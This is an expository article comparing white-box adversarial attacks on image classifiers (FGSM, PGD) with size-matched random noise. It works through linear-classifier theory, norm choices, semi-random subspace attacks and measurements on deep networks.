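# How much an attacker gains from knowing a neural network's internals

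## What is compared when an attack is set against random noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. An attacker who knows the network's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute such a change directly. Random noise of the same size usually leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers often treat the difference between the two as a measure of how much knowing the network helps an attacker. The difference is large, but it combines several advantages and depends on what "the same size" means.

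A small network correctly labels an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. An attacker who has the weights changes the pixels by an average of about 0.06 (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the network labels the image as a different digit, although a person sees hardly any change. If someone without the weights instead adds one draw of Gaussian noise of the same average size, the label almost always stays correct.

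*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which began the modern study of adversarial inputs, compared computed perturbations with random noise. It tested three small networks that misclassified 2.0 to 2.1% of unaltered test images of digits. Perturbations computed for each network raised its error rate to 100%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised it only to between 2.2 and 2.6%. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left 51% of them correctly classified. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, and said they did not know how common the pockets are.

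### How the attacker computes the change

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each class. For a 32×32 colour image, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where that answer switches from one class to another.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Computing this gradient takes one backward pass through the network, which requires the weights. An attacker who can do this is called a white-box attacker.

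The attacker also needs a limit, because otherwise they could simply replace the digit with another digit. A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. Three norms are common in this field. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, a claim of robustness has no definite meaning unless it specifies both the norm and the radius ε.

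The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss, throws away everything but the sign of each entry, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the rest, so the best step depends only on the gradient's signs: +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is along the gradient itself.

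One step is often enough to cause an error. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made a maxout network (a type of deep network) misclassify 89.4% of images and a shallow classifier misclassify 99.9%. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records that ε = 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, change its label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

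Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a reason why noise does so little. Noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so the pixel changes that help the attack and those that hinder it tend to cancel. They also trained networks on noisy images, which gave little protection because the noise almost never produced the inputs on which the network was weak. FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of images when the training noise was a random +ε or −ε at each pixel, and on 90.4% when it was uniform between the two. Training on FGSM images lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

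FGSM relies on the gradient at a single point, and the loss may bend before the step is complete. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, the attacker

1. starts from a random point within the budget around the image;
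2. adds a small step α times the sign of the gradient at the current point;
3. projects back into the budget, which under the ℓ∞ norm means resetting any value that has moved by more than ε to the limit;
4. repeats the previous two steps a fixed number of times.

In adversarial training, an attack perturbs the training images at each round, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the attack used in training took seven steps of size 2, with ε set to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

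Neither an attack nor random noise is certain to find the worst perturbation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note that even an attack built to find the smallest successful perturbation gives only an upper bound on the true minimum distance. A better attack can therefore widen the measured gap between attack and noise, and a small gap may only mean that the attack was poor.

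### Three ways to state the difference

The distance ratio is the random distance divided by the adversarial distance. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) defined both distances for a single image in *Robustness of classifiers*. The adversarial distance is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The random distance is how far one must travel along a randomly chosen line, in either direction, before the answer changes. For a photograph of a cauliflower that an image network labeled "artichoke" after perturbation, they put the ratio at about 400, roughly √d for images of that size.

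The error gap is the error rate under attack minus the error rate under matched noise, meaning random noise with the same norm or budget as the attack. For the three MNIST networks, it was between 97 and 98 percentage points. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, covers both sides of this comparison. Adversarial robustness depends on whether any perturbation within the budget causes an error, while probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that leave the answer correct.

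The failure probability for an image is the chance that one random perturbation of a given size changes a correct answer. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed this measure in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* because the smallest adversarial distance is a poor guide to how common adversarial examples are. In their image experiments, the noise is uniform in a ball of radius ε, so the failure probability is the fraction of the ball where the answer is wrong.

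The fraction of random perturbations that cause an error can be very hard to estimate. If it is one in a million, 10,000 random draws will show no failure 99 times out of 100. Webb and colleagues addressed this with multi-level splitting, an older technique for rare events. The method draws a batch of perturbations, keeps those that bring the network's scores closest to an error, generates a new batch from them, and repeats until some cause an error. If a tenth survive each round, six rounds reach a probability of one in a million, without any single round depending on a rare event.

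The distance ratio and the error gap can disagree even about a single network. Suppose an image lies 0.1 from the decision boundary and random noise needs a length of about 5 to change the answer. The distance ratio is 50, whatever the budget. The error gap is zero at a budget of 0.05, where neither attack nor noise succeeds. It is close to 100 points at a budget of 1, and shrinks again at a budget of 10, where noise often succeeds too. A result based on the error gap at one budget can therefore depend on which budget was chosen. Scionis and colleagues found that different defences' curves of accuracy against the budget, ε, cross. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, moving ε away from a leading benchmark's value shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

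Two networks can also fail at different rates under random noise when their decision boundaries are equally close to an image. If the boundary is 0.1 away in both, noise of length 1 may still change the answer once in a thousand draws for one network and once in a billion for the other. A test with one draw per image would report practically the same error gap for both. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training improves both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, while methods aimed at random perturbations keep probabilistic robustness high but give up some adversarial robustness. Defending a network with those methods may therefore widen the error gap even though the attacker knows nothing new.

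### What "the same size" means

Two perturbations can be the same size in one norm but very different sizes in another. CIFAR-10 images, for example, have d = 3,072 values, and an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 on the 0–1 scale limits how far each value can move. FGSM moves every value by the full ε, so its perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, about 1.74. Uniform noise within the same budget moves each value by a random amount between −ε and ε. The average square of that amount is ε²/3, so the noise has an ℓ2 length of about ε√(d/3), or 1.00. The attack is therefore about 1.7 times as long as the noise, and part of any difference in their effects comes from length alone.

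The table gives approximate sizes for the usual choices, before any clipping.

| Perturbation, d = 3,072 | Largest change (ℓ∞) | Length (ℓ2) | Sum of changes (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign attack, every value ±8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| Random signs, every value ±8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| Uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255 | just under 8/255 | 1.00 | 48 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 8/255 | 30/255 | 1.74 | 77 |
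| Gaussian noise rescaled to a largest change of 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.47 | 21 |

Random signs are the best match for a sign attack, since the two have the same size in all three norms and differ only in which pixels go up and which go down. Gaussian noise has a length very close to σ√d in high dimensions (here the typical deviation is about 0.02), so it matches well under ℓ2, but a few of its values are almost four times as large as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

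The last row is relevant to *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026). Rossolini draws a Gaussian vector and projects it onto the sphere of the chosen norm to obtain noise of fixed magnitude. This samples the ℓ2 sphere exactly and other spheres only approximately. If the projection divides the vector by its norm, as in the paper's appendix, the ℓ∞ noise has little more than a quarter of the ℓ2 length of a sign attack at the same budget.

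It makes little difference whether the noise is drawn from a whole ball or only from its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, half the volume of an ℓ2 ball lies in the outermost 0.02% of its radius, so a uniform draw from the ball is nearly on the sphere. A uniform draw from an ℓ∞ box also lands near the surface, because at least some of the 3,072 values will almost always be close to the limit. However, it does matter whether the noise is at a corner of the box, where every value is at its limit, or elsewhere on a face.

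Pixel values also have a valid range. Attack code usually enforces it by clipping values that fall outside, as the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, while Szegedy and colleagues made it a constraint on the search. Clipping matters on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. A pixel at exactly 0 loses every downward change, and if all the pixels sat at one end of the range, clipped Gaussian noise would keep only about 70% of its ℓ2 length. An attack that searches within the valid range can choose changes that clipping won't remove, so a fair comparison measures both perturbations after clipping.

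### What the attacker has that the noise lacks

Even when the attack and the noise are properly matched in size, a white-box attacker has advantages over a single random draw besides knowing the weights. The attacker can tell from the network's outputs and gradients whether a change is working, and also uses computation to search. Several intermediate attackers have some of these advantages without the others.

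| Attacker | Knowledge of weights | Feedback from the target | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw of noise | none | none | none |
| Best-of-N noise | none | whether each draw succeeded | N independent tries |
| Transfer attack | those of a similar network, the surrogate | none | gradient steps on the surrogate |
| Query attack | none | outputs for chosen inputs | each query builds on earlier ones |
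| White-box attack | full | outputs and gradients | gradient steps on the target |

The order of transfer and query attackers is only approximate. A transfer attacker with a near-copy of the target may do better than a query attacker with few queries, and worse than one with a great many. Transfer beat noise in the MNIST experiment, where perturbations computed for one network caused error rates of 5 to 26% on the others.

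More computation can make an attack stronger even when the attacker's knowledge stays the same. Single-step FGSM reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 56.1%, while 20-step PGD reduced it to 45.8%. Both attackers knew every weight, so the additional drop of about ten percentage points came from the longer search.

The number of tries can also favour the noise. If one draw makes the network fail with probability p, then N independent draws include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Twenty steps of PGD take about 40 passes through the network, counting both forward and backward passes. The same number of passes would allow 40 draws of noise, which at p = 0.001 would find a failure about 4% of the time. Rossolini tried up to 700,000 draws on each image, enough for an even chance of finding a failure when p is one in a million.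 That is far more computation than PGD needs, so any remaining gap cannot come from the attack having had more tries.

The usual comparison sets one draw of random noise against a white-box attack, and the two differ in knowledge, feedback and search. The 97-point gap on MNIST therefore measures the combined effect of all three, not the effect of knowing the weights alone. If a query attack did as well as the white-box attack, most of the gap would come from feedback and search. If query attacks did no better than best-of-N noise, and transfer attacks also failed, the attacker's gain would come mainly from knowing the weights.

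## A linear classifier, where the gap can be calculated

For a linear classifier, pencil and paper are enough to find both the smallest attack and the chance that random noise succeeds. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

f(x) = w·x + b

The classifier assigns x to one class when f(x) is positive and to the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0.

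A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, however large δ is. Among perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, those that point along w or directly against it change the output most, by their length times ‖w‖, the ℓ2 length of w. The attacker has to bring f(x) to zero, so the smallest adversarial perturbation has length r = |f(x)|/‖w‖. It points against w if f(x) is positive and along w if f(x) is negative.

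Random noise rarely points in that direction. The squares of the d components of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so the squared component along any fixed direction averages 1/d. The component along w is typically about 1/√d in size, and half the time it points away from the boundary. Noise of length η moves the output by only about η‖w‖/√d, so it must have a length of about √d · r to reach the boundary.

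For a 32×32 colour image, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. If every weight is +1 or −1 and r = 0.1, the attacker shifts each value by 0.0018 on the 0–1 scale, which is less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. All 3,072 shifts push the output the same way and together move it by 5.5, just enough to reach the decision boundary. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of them cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.1. For random signs to typically move it by 5.5, each value has to change by 0.1, or about 25 of those 8-bit steps.

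### The theorem and its proof

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned this estimate into a theorem. They fix a small failure probability q and define the random distance of an input as the radius of the largest sphere around it on which at most a share q of the points get a different answer. They then average this distance, and the adversarial distance, over the data. For any linear classifier and any q below 1/12, the average random distance is at least

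√d / √(2 ln(2/q))

times the average adversarial distance, and at most

√d / √(1 − 12q)

times it. Neither factor depends on the weights or the data.

Random noise of length η moves the input to a point on a sphere of radius η around it, and causes an error if that point is beyond the boundary. The boundary is flat, so it cuts off a spherical cap, and the probability of an error is the cap's share of the sphere's area. On a sphere rescaled to radius 1, the cap contains the points whose component in the attack direction is at least τ = r/η. Starting from a textbook result on caps, Fawzi and colleagues show that the share lies between (1 − τ²)^d / 12 and 2·exp(−τ²d/2). Setting the upper bound equal to q and solving for η gives a radius at which noise causes an error with probability at most q. Setting the lower bound equal to q gives a radius at which the probability is at least q, and this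 step requires 12q < 1. Both radii are fixed multiples of r, so the bounds still hold after the averaging.

For d = 3,072 and q = 1%, the theorem gives a random distance between 17r and 59r, and a sharper bound in the same paper lowers the upper limit to 38r. The true value is about 24r. In high dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along w very nearly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the random distance at q = 1% is about √d/2.33 times r.

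That prediction fits the paper's measurements well. Fawzi and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, a standard linear classifier, on images rescaled to length 1, and estimated the random distance from 500 draws per radius at q = 1%. For telling the digit 4 from the digit 5 on MNIST, the average adversarial distance was 0.08 and the random distance 0.97, a ratio of 12.1. The formula gives 12.0 for 784 pixels. For telling airplanes from automobiles on CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of 23.5, and the formula gives 23.8. The agreement is partly luck, since the paper gives the adversarial distances to only two decimals and 0.04 could be anything from 0.035 to 0.045. In both tasks, though, the classifier tolerated random noise about as long as the image itself.

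The ratio is the same for every linear classifier with d inputs, good or bad, so it can't explain why r is small. Fawzi and colleagues explain that with a separate bound. If the two classes are equally common, b is zero, and the classifier makes no errors, the average r is at most half the distance between the two classes' average images. Classification errors loosen the bound. The half-distance was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. Photographs of airplanes vary so much that their average is close to the average photograph of an automobile, and a linear classifier can use little besides the difference between those averages.

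They also built a toy task that shows this. Each image contains one vertical or horizontal line and a faint brightness offset across the whole image, positive for vertical lines and negative for horizontal ones. A linear classifier can reach zero errors by adding up the pixels, which detects the offset and ignores the line. An attacker can fool the classifier just by reversing the offset, which a viewer would hardly notice. When the offset shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, r stays at 0.1 at every image size, while the random distance grows with image size and is at least 15 times r at d = 2,500.

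### The chance that noise succeeds at each length

The exact failure probability comes from the area of the cap. Cook (2023), in *Area and volume of hypersphere cap*, gives the formula for a cap that extends to an angle θ from its centre, as a share of the whole sphere:

½ · I_s((d − 1)/2, ½), with s = sin²θ

Here I is the regularized incomplete beta function. *Incomplete beta*, a reference page for the statistical software Stan, defines I_s(a, b) as the integral of u^(a−1)·(1 − u)^(b−1) from 0 to s, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1.

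Noise of length 2r reaches the boundary only if its component in the attack direction is at least half its length, which means it must point within θ = 60° of that direction. Then sin²θ = ¾, and for d = 3,072 the share of directions within that angle is ½ · I_¾(1535.5, ½), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴. The table gives the chance for other lengths.

| Length of the noise | Chance that one draw changes the answer |
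|---|---|
| 2r | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |
| 5r | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 10r | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 24r | 1% |
| 55r | 16% |
| 100r | 29% |
| no limit | approaches 50% |

The chance never passes 50%, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. The distance ratio in the previous section allows travel in both directions along a random line, which doubles every entry. Half of all random lines then reach the boundary within about 82r. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues proved bounds for this two-way version that cover linear classifiers with any number of classes. For a single random line and two classes, the bounds put the ratio between 0.31√d and 33√d with a probability of at least 70%. Some of that width is unavoidable, since a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

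For noise of length 2r, the normal approximation gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹, which is too high by a factor of 10²⁵. The exact density of the component τ falls off roughly as (1 − τ²)^(d/2), whose logarithm is −(d/2)(τ² + τ⁴/2 + …), and the normal curve keeps only the first term. The missing terms are negligible at τ = 1/55, but at τ = ½, multiplied by d/2 = 1,536, they lower the logarithm by almost 60. They reflect the vector's fixed length, since if one component takes a quarter of the squared length, the other 3,071 have to share what is left. Gaussian noise doesn't have this constraint because its length can vary. For Gaussian noise whose typical length is 2r, 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ is therefore correct, and nearly all the successes come from unusually long draws, of about 2.2r.

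No experiment can reach either number, and repeated tries don't help much at greater lengths either. With 700,000 draws, the most that Rossolini used per image, best-of-N noise needs a length of about 12r for an even chance of success. With a billion draws, it still needs about 9r. An attacker who knows w needs only one try at length r.

### Other norms and sparse weights

The attacker's best perturbation depends on which norm limits its size. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the fast gradient sign method is optimal against a linear classifier and changes the output by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ1 budget of ε, the best attack puts the whole change on the input with the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞, and changes the output by ε‖w‖∞.

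Uniform noise between −ε and ε moves the output by about ε‖w‖₂/√3 (one standard deviation), so it has to be √3·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as large as the ℓ∞ attack to move it as far. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about √(2d/π), or 44 for d = 3,072, and the ratio is about 77. If the noise is instead ε with a random sign in each coordinate, the factor of √3 disappears and the ratio is about 44. For noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ1 ball of radius ε, the standard deviation of the output is about √2·ε‖w‖₂/d. The largest of 3,072 normally distributed weights is typically about 3.7 standard deviations in magnitude, so the ℓ1 ratio is about 145.

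Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved a general version. For noise drawn uniformly from the ball of any norm ℓp, with p from 1 to infinity, the ratio is

d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1,

up to constants that depend only on the failure probability. For p = 2 the weights drop out and √d is left. For every other norm the ratio depends on how the classifier spreads its weight over the inputs.

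The next table shows the gap for d = 3,072. Each entry is the size noise must be for its typical push to reach the boundary, divided by the size of the smallest attack in the same norm.

| Weights | ℓ∞ ratio | ℓ2 ratio | ℓ1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of equal size | 96 | 55 | 39 |
| Normally distributed | 77 | 55 | 145 |
| 100 of equal size, the rest zero | 17 | 55 | 217 |
| One weight, the rest zero | 1.7 | 55 | 2,172 |

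Suppose that all four classifiers have the same ‖w‖₂ and the same output f(x). Then the noise distance is the same for every classifier within each column, and only the attack distance changes. Concentrating the weight on a few inputs stops an ℓ∞ attacker from adding up thousands of tiny changes, but it gives an ℓ1 attacker a better single input to change. A sparse classifier's small ℓ∞ gap therefore reflects real protection against ℓ∞ attacks, but the classifier is more exposed to attacks that change a few values a lot.

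Franceschi and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ problem has only one dimension when a single weight is nonzero. A random-sign perturbation of the same size as the attack then succeeds half the time, and an attacker who knows the classifier gains only the direction in which to move one number.

Franceschi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 84% accuracy. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the radius at which 1.5% of uniform draws caused an error, and they repeated the search for a range of norms. A formula that assumes randomly oriented weights, with one constant fitted to the data, came close to the measured radii across that range.

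### What the attacker has to know

The ℓ2 attacker needs to know nothing about the classifier except the direction of w. The constant b and the length of w affect how far an input is from the boundary, but an attacker who uses the whole budget doesn't need to know that distance. The same perturbation works on every input that is on one side of the boundary and close enough for the budget to reach across, and its negative works for such inputs on the other side. An attacker who doesn't know which side an input is on can try both.

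Under other norms, the attacker needs to know less about the weights. Under ℓ∞, their signs are enough. Under ℓ1, the attacker needs only the position and sign of the largest weight, which leaves 6,144 possibilities. Someone who doesn't know the weights can try them all and see which one works, so feedback closes the whole ℓ1 gap. Under ℓ2, the same number of random draws has an even chance of success only at about 15r.

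An attacker can also learn the direction without being given the weights. If the classifier returns the number f(x) and not just a class, raising one input value by 1 changes the output by exactly that value's weight, so 3,073 outputs are enough to calculate w and b. In the linear case, the gap therefore measures how much an attacker gains from knowing a direction, however the attacker learned it.

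An approximate direction helps the attacker nearly as much as the exact one. If the attacker moves at an angle θ to the correct direction, each unit of length changes the output by ‖w‖cos θ instead of ‖w‖. The attack therefore needs a length of r/cos θ, and the ratio falls from √d to √d·cos θ.

| Error in the direction | Length needed | Advantage over typical noise, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | r | 55 |
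| 30° | 1.2r | 48 |
| 60° | 2r | 28 |
| 80° | 5.8r | 9.6 |
| 85° | 11r | 4.8 |
| 89° | 57r | 1.0 |

An estimate of w that is off by 60° keeps half of the advantage. It succeeds every time at length 2r. Random noise of that length succeeds with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴, because it would have to land within 60° of w by chance. A random direction is typically about 89° from w, so the last row is no better than noise.

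Large errors in the individual weights weaken the attack surprisingly little. If the attacker's estimate of each weight has an independent random error as large as a typical weight, θ is about 45° and the ratio is still 39. With errors three times as large as the weights, it is about 18. The effect of a sign attack is also multiplied by cos θ when the weights and the errors are normally distributed. At 60°, the attacker has a third of the signs wrong but still gets half of the full effect, because the wrong signs are mostly on small weights, which contribute little to it.

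An attacker can also use partial knowledge of the classifier to shape the noise. Franceschi and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its expected squared length is 1, has to be made about ‖w‖/‖√Σ·w‖ times as long as the attack. For the classifier with 100 equal weights and the rest zero, an attacker who knows which 100 inputs matter, but not the signs of their weights, can put all the noise on those inputs. The noise then has to be only 10 times as long as the attack, instead of 55. Confining the noise to 100 inputs chosen at random gives no advantage on average.

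### What the linear case leaves out

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attacker needs only one step. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one image to the next and along the path of the attack. An attacker who has learned the right direction for one image may have to start again for another, so it is more useful to know the weights, which let the attacker recompute the gradient at any point.

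Having more classes can make noise more likely to succeed, because a classifier with ten classes has up to nine boundaries around an input and noise only has to cross one of them. If all nine were at distance r in perpendicular directions, the 16% chance at length 55r would rise to about 79%, but the chance at length 2r would still be below 10⁻¹⁹². The calculations ignore the valid range of pixel values, and clipping pixels to that range affects long noise more than a short attack.

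Everything else here assumes that the boundary is flat. The attack only needs it to be roughly flat out to distance r, but the √d estimate for noise needs it to stay roughly flat over a region dozens of times wider. The random distance shrinks if the boundary bends toward the input and grows if it bends away. Fawzi and colleagues found that mild nonlinearity made little difference. Support vector machines with quadratic and cubic boundaries had ratios of about 11 on the digits and 22 to 24 on the photographs, close to the linear values. Deep networks can bend their boundaries far more than a cubic can, and whether they do so near real images has to be measured.

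## Deep image classifiers and attacks confined to a subspace

The decision boundary of a deep network can be curved, so the √d rule for linear classifiers could fail in either direction. Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule in 2016 without mapping the boundary. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the network but restricted its perturbations to a random subspace, and checked whether the attack became harder at the rate a flat boundary implies.

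### The best attack within a few random directions

In a semi-random attack, the attacker can perturb the input only by linear combinations of m random directions. The semi-random perturbation is the shortest such combination that changes the network's classification. When m = d, the dimension of the input space, this is the ordinary adversarial perturbation. When m = 1, the attacker can choose only which way to move along a single random line and how far.

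For a linear classifier with weights w, the attacker moves along the part of w that lies inside the subspace. A random subspace of dimension m contains on average a share m/d of the squared length of w, so that part has a length of about √(m/d)·‖w‖. The shortest perturbation in the subspace is therefore about

√(d/m) · r

where r is again the adversarial distance. Fawzi and colleagues proved bounds around this value. With two classes and at least 250 dimensions, the semi-random distance is between 0.89 and 1.14 times √(d/m)·r with a probability of at least 70%.

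Because of the square root, searching within 1% of the dimensions makes the perturbation only about 10 times as long. For a 32×32 colour image, 1% is 31 random directions out of 3,072. A search within them typically succeeds at length 10r, while random noise of the same length succeeds about once in 70 million tries. The attacker also needs to know much less about the classifier, because the slopes along those 31 directions are enough to compute the perturbation.

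### Why curvature matters

Suppose d = 3,072 and the wrong class fills a ball of radius 100r whose surface comes within r of the image. The white-box attack still needs only length r. But a straight line from the image hits the ball only if it points within about 82° of the attack direction, and fewer than one random line in 100 trillion does. Noise of any length therefore almost never succeeds, and even the search in 31 random directions nearly always misses the ball.

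Suppose instead that the correct class fills a ball of radius 100r and the image lies inside it, r from the surface. Every line leaves the ball, and a typical random line does so after about 12r, compared with 55r for a flat boundary. The attack is equally easy in both cases, but the distance ratio is about 12 here and has no useful upper limit in the other.

The farther a perturbation travels sideways, the flatter the boundary has to be. At a sideways distance s from the nearest boundary point, the gap between a surface with radius of curvature R and its tangent plane is about s²/2R. A semi-random perturbation has length √(d/m)·r and is nearly all sideways, so the gap is about (d/m)·r²/2R. To keep this gap below a tenth of r, R must be at least 5(d/m)·r.

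The theorem for nonlinear classifiers has a condition of the same form. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. They take the smaller of the two sides' balls, then the smallest over the whole boundary between two classes, and define the curvature κ as 1 divided by its radius. The √(d/m) rule holds, up to constants, if

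κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ is close to 1 for large m but grows quickly when m is small. For an ImageNet network (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs) and m = d/100, the radius has to be at least about 550r. For a single random line and d = 3,072, the same level of confidence requires about 17 million r, because the theorem then has to cover lines that run almost parallel to the boundary.

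The condition applies to each pair of classes separately. Where the boundaries of two classes meet, the combined boundary can have a sharp corner even for a linear classifier, and the theorem allows for that.

### Measurements on four networks

To test the rule, Fawzi and colleagues divided each image's semi-random distance by its adversarial distance and multiplied the ratio by √(m/d). They averaged this over 1,000 images, drawing a new subspace for each. The result, β, is 1 if the rule holds exactly. The table gives means and standard deviations for LeNet, a small early network, and for VGG-F and VGG-19, which are larger networks for ImageNet.

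| Network and data | m = d/4 | d/16 | d/36 | d/64 | d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

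No mean is more than 10% above the rule. Much of the spread on MNIST comes from the random choice of subspace, which has only about eight dimensions at m = d/100. Even a flat boundary between two classes would give about 1.11 ± 0.33 there. On ImageNet, m = d/100 is about 1,500 dimensions, and the random choice of subspace would give a spread of only 0.02, so the measured 0.06 and 0.08 reflect real differences between images or errors in the search. Fawzi and colleagues estimated both distances with a method similar to DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. This kind of search can miss the shortest perturbation, so the estimate of β could be too high or too low.

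The table stops at m = d/100, so its β values alone can't establish the √d ratio for purely random directions, m = 1. If the wrong class filled a ball of radius 1,400r, β at m = d/100 would be about 1.04, the value the two ImageNet networks show. But with 150,000 input values, a typical random line would miss the ball unless the ball's radius were at least 300,000r. Curvature that barely affects the values in the table could therefore make random noise almost harmless.

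For the random case, Fawzi and colleagues drew slices of the decision boundaries of three networks, in the plane that contains the adversarial perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries look nearly straight except where two classes' boundaries meet. Curvature estimated from the slices satisfies the theorem's condition down to about m = d/1,000. However, a slice along a random direction shows typical curvature, while the theorem depends on the maximum curvature anywhere on the boundary, κ. They did not estimate κ because it is hard to approximate in high dimensions.

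They also tried a nonrandom subspace, spanned by copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in many sizes and positions. It had one dimension for every 228 in the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, made the network label a photograph "pineapple". If the subspace behaved like a random one, the restriction made the perturbation only about 15 times as long as it would otherwise have been.

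### Random noise against a deep network

In 2018, Franceschi and colleagues measured the missing case, purely random noise. They also replaced the curvature condition with one that suits modern networks better. Many networks are built from exactly linear pieces, so their boundaries have flat facets that meet at creases, where no ball fits, however small.

Their condition allows the boundary to have creases, as long as the part within reach of the noise stays between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image. Within that reach, every point before the nearer plane must keep the image's label, and every point beyond the farther plane must have a different one. The formulas for linear classifiers then carry over to uniform noise in any ℓp ball and to Gaussian noise with any covariance. The gradient at the nearest boundary point replaces w, and the bounds widen by factors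 of 1 − γ and 1 + γ, with slightly looser constants for Gaussian noise. The condition only needs to hold with high probability, since the noise rarely lands where it fails.

Franceschi and colleagues used 200 ImageNet images to measure the radius at which 1.5% of uniform noise draws changed VGG-19's label. They predicted this radius from the adversarial distance, using the formula they had fitted to a linear classifier of handwritten digits without refitting its one constant. The predictions were close to the measured radii for every norm they tested. Under ℓ2, the formula gives a noise radius of about half of √d times the adversarial distance, or roughly 200 times for an image of this size. If the wrong class were a ball of radius 1,400r, noise would have been far less effective. Any curvature in the network's decision boundary must therefore largely average out along random directions.

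Rounding pixel values to fewer levels is a practical example, because it acts much like uniform noise. Franceschi and colleagues used the ℓ∞ adversarial distance of each of 8,000 images to predict how many bits per value the image needed to keep its label, and the prediction was a good approximation. Most images needed only about three bits, or eight levels, although rounding to that level visibly degraded them.

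The prediction was less accurate when the noise depended on the image. One test on 30,000 images added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. The formula predicted that the noise needed for a 15% error rate would be between ½√d and 2√d times the adversarial distance. Most images fell within that range, but some with many white pixels needed more noise. White pixels often belong to the background. The formula assumes that the gradient is not concentrated on particular pixels, so if the network's output depends less on the background, noise there has less effect than predicted.

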